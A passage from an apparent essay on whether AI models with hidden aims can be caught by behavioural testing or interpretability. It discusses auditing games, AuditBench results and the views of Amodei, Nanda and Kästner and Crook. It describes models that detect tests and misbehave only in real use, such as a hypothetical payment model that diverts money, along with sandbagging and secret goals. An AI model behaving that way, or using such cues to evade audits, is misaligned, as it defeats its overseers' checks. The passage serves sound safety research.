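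Auditors don't have the inputs that would reveal the hidden aim. Suppose a model manages a company's payments and diverts money only after a bank has confirmed several large transfers. Auditors can write imitation confirmations, but a model trained on many real ones might detect the difference from the format of a reference number. The auditors can improve their imitations, but they won't know when they are good enough, because a model that detects the test will behave as well as an honest one.

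In Shen's formula, evidence should change our estimate only if a model that will break the contract is more or less likely to produce it than one that will keep it. A model that will steal in real use but can detect tests is as likely to get a perfect test result as one that will never steal, so the result doesn't help auditors distinguish them, however often they repeat the test. Being free to run a model is enough for trust when the tests resemble real use in every way that affects the model. That is a reasonable assumption for a heart monitor, but not for a model that may be able to detect tests.

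Amodei makes a similar point by comparing looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. We might learn something from the answer, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

In 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran auditing games with models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify them, but this doesn't show that access to their internals would have been enough.

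Auditors can also combine inspecting a model with running it. In another 2025 paper, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues took models that could recognise a test and altered their activations so that the models behaved as they would in real use. Auditors need access to a model's internals to do this, but they still have to run the model to see what it does. So Shen seems right that running a model is necessary but, for models like these, wrong that it is sufficient.

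### One finding or the whole organisation

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) ask for more than the auditors did. They argue that safety requires an account of how a trained system is organised as a whole. Methods such as LIME each explain one narrow aspect of a single decision, and Kästner and Crook don't think any number of these explanations will add up to an understanding of the system. They argue that researchers should instead study a network as biologists study an organism, by identifying its parts, working out what each one does and changing them experimentally.

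Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Researchers stuck a paper label marked "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have predicted this, and learning that the label influenced the answer doesn't help much. But the researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, they could easily explain the mistake and expect similar ones with other labels. Kästner and Crook point out that such a weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans airport luggage for weapons.

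The example shows why people can't rely on testing alone, since nobody can try every combination of object and label. But the researchers could predict CLIP's mistake from one fact about some of its units, without an account of the whole system or even of how it recognises apples. A targeted finding was also enough in the audits.

An account of a whole language model would also be far too long to grasp, for the same reasons that a terabyte of weights is so hard to compress. Kästner and Crook expect such explanations to consist of diagrams with text, and accept that producing them would take much more time and labour than current methods do. An account that described only the main parts could still be useful, but it would be a summary and might omit a hidden aim.

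Kästner and Crook are more convincing when they argue that a series of separate findings leaves out how a model's behaviours are connected. An auditor who discovers that a model is sceptical of AI regulation doesn't know whether this is an isolated quirk or a sign of some broader aim, and can only tell by learning how the behaviour relates to the rest of the model. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations". Kästner and Crook read this as requiring a detailed understanding of how the trained system is organised, though the overseer of a credit scorer could arguably meet the requirement with a list of well-tested facts.

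### How reliable inspection could become

Amodei hopes that researchers will be able to give a model something like an MRI scan that would very likely reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. Developers could then retrain the model and scan it again. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on this being possible within five to ten years. He also worried that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted governments and companies to use any lead they had to give interpretability time to catch up. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

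The *AuditBench* results from February 2026 fell far short of that goal. Even in the most favourable case, the agent with internal tools failed in more than half its runs on average. The agent was a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a better setup could have improved its results. Reading the activations was difficult, but the agent also failed to use correct readings, and more accurate readings wouldn't fix that.

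Neel Nanda, first author of the addition-network study, once shared Amodei's hope but argued against it in May 2025. The usual argument for that hope is that a deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want to hear, but its internal workings are much harder to fake. Nanda agrees that this is a serious problem for behavioural tests, but he objects that people judge interpretability less strictly, although it also has deep problems. Its tools reproduce a model's activations with errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may just have missed it. He expects neither approach to provide highly reliable protection against an AI far more intelligent than people, unless there is a major breakthrough.

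He recommends using many imperfect methods together. Auditors can also improve behavioural tests, for instance by editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it, or by putting the same questions to many copies that can't coordinate their answers.

Combining methods helps most if they fail in different cases. Suppose conversations miss one dangerous model in five and internal tools miss one in two. If the failures are unrelated, both will miss only one dangerous model in ten. If the internal tools find only models that the conversations already catch, they add nothing. *AuditBench* gives an example of differing failures, although both methods in it were behavioural. The agent found that a model deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs when it could read transcripts from another auditing program, and in 17 when it could only converse.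 With a model that secretly put animal welfare first, it succeeded in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without them.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been their leading approach. AI Frontiers reports that the results had disappointed them and that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as further evidence that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", and advise planning on the assumption that interpretability won't work.

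That judgement seems too harsh. Internal tools were key to the agents' success in Anthropic's game and made a large difference with the model that was sceptical about regulation. But methods that need fewer resources and don't look inside the model did slightly better on that model, so the case for internal tools depends on their finding aims that these methods miss.
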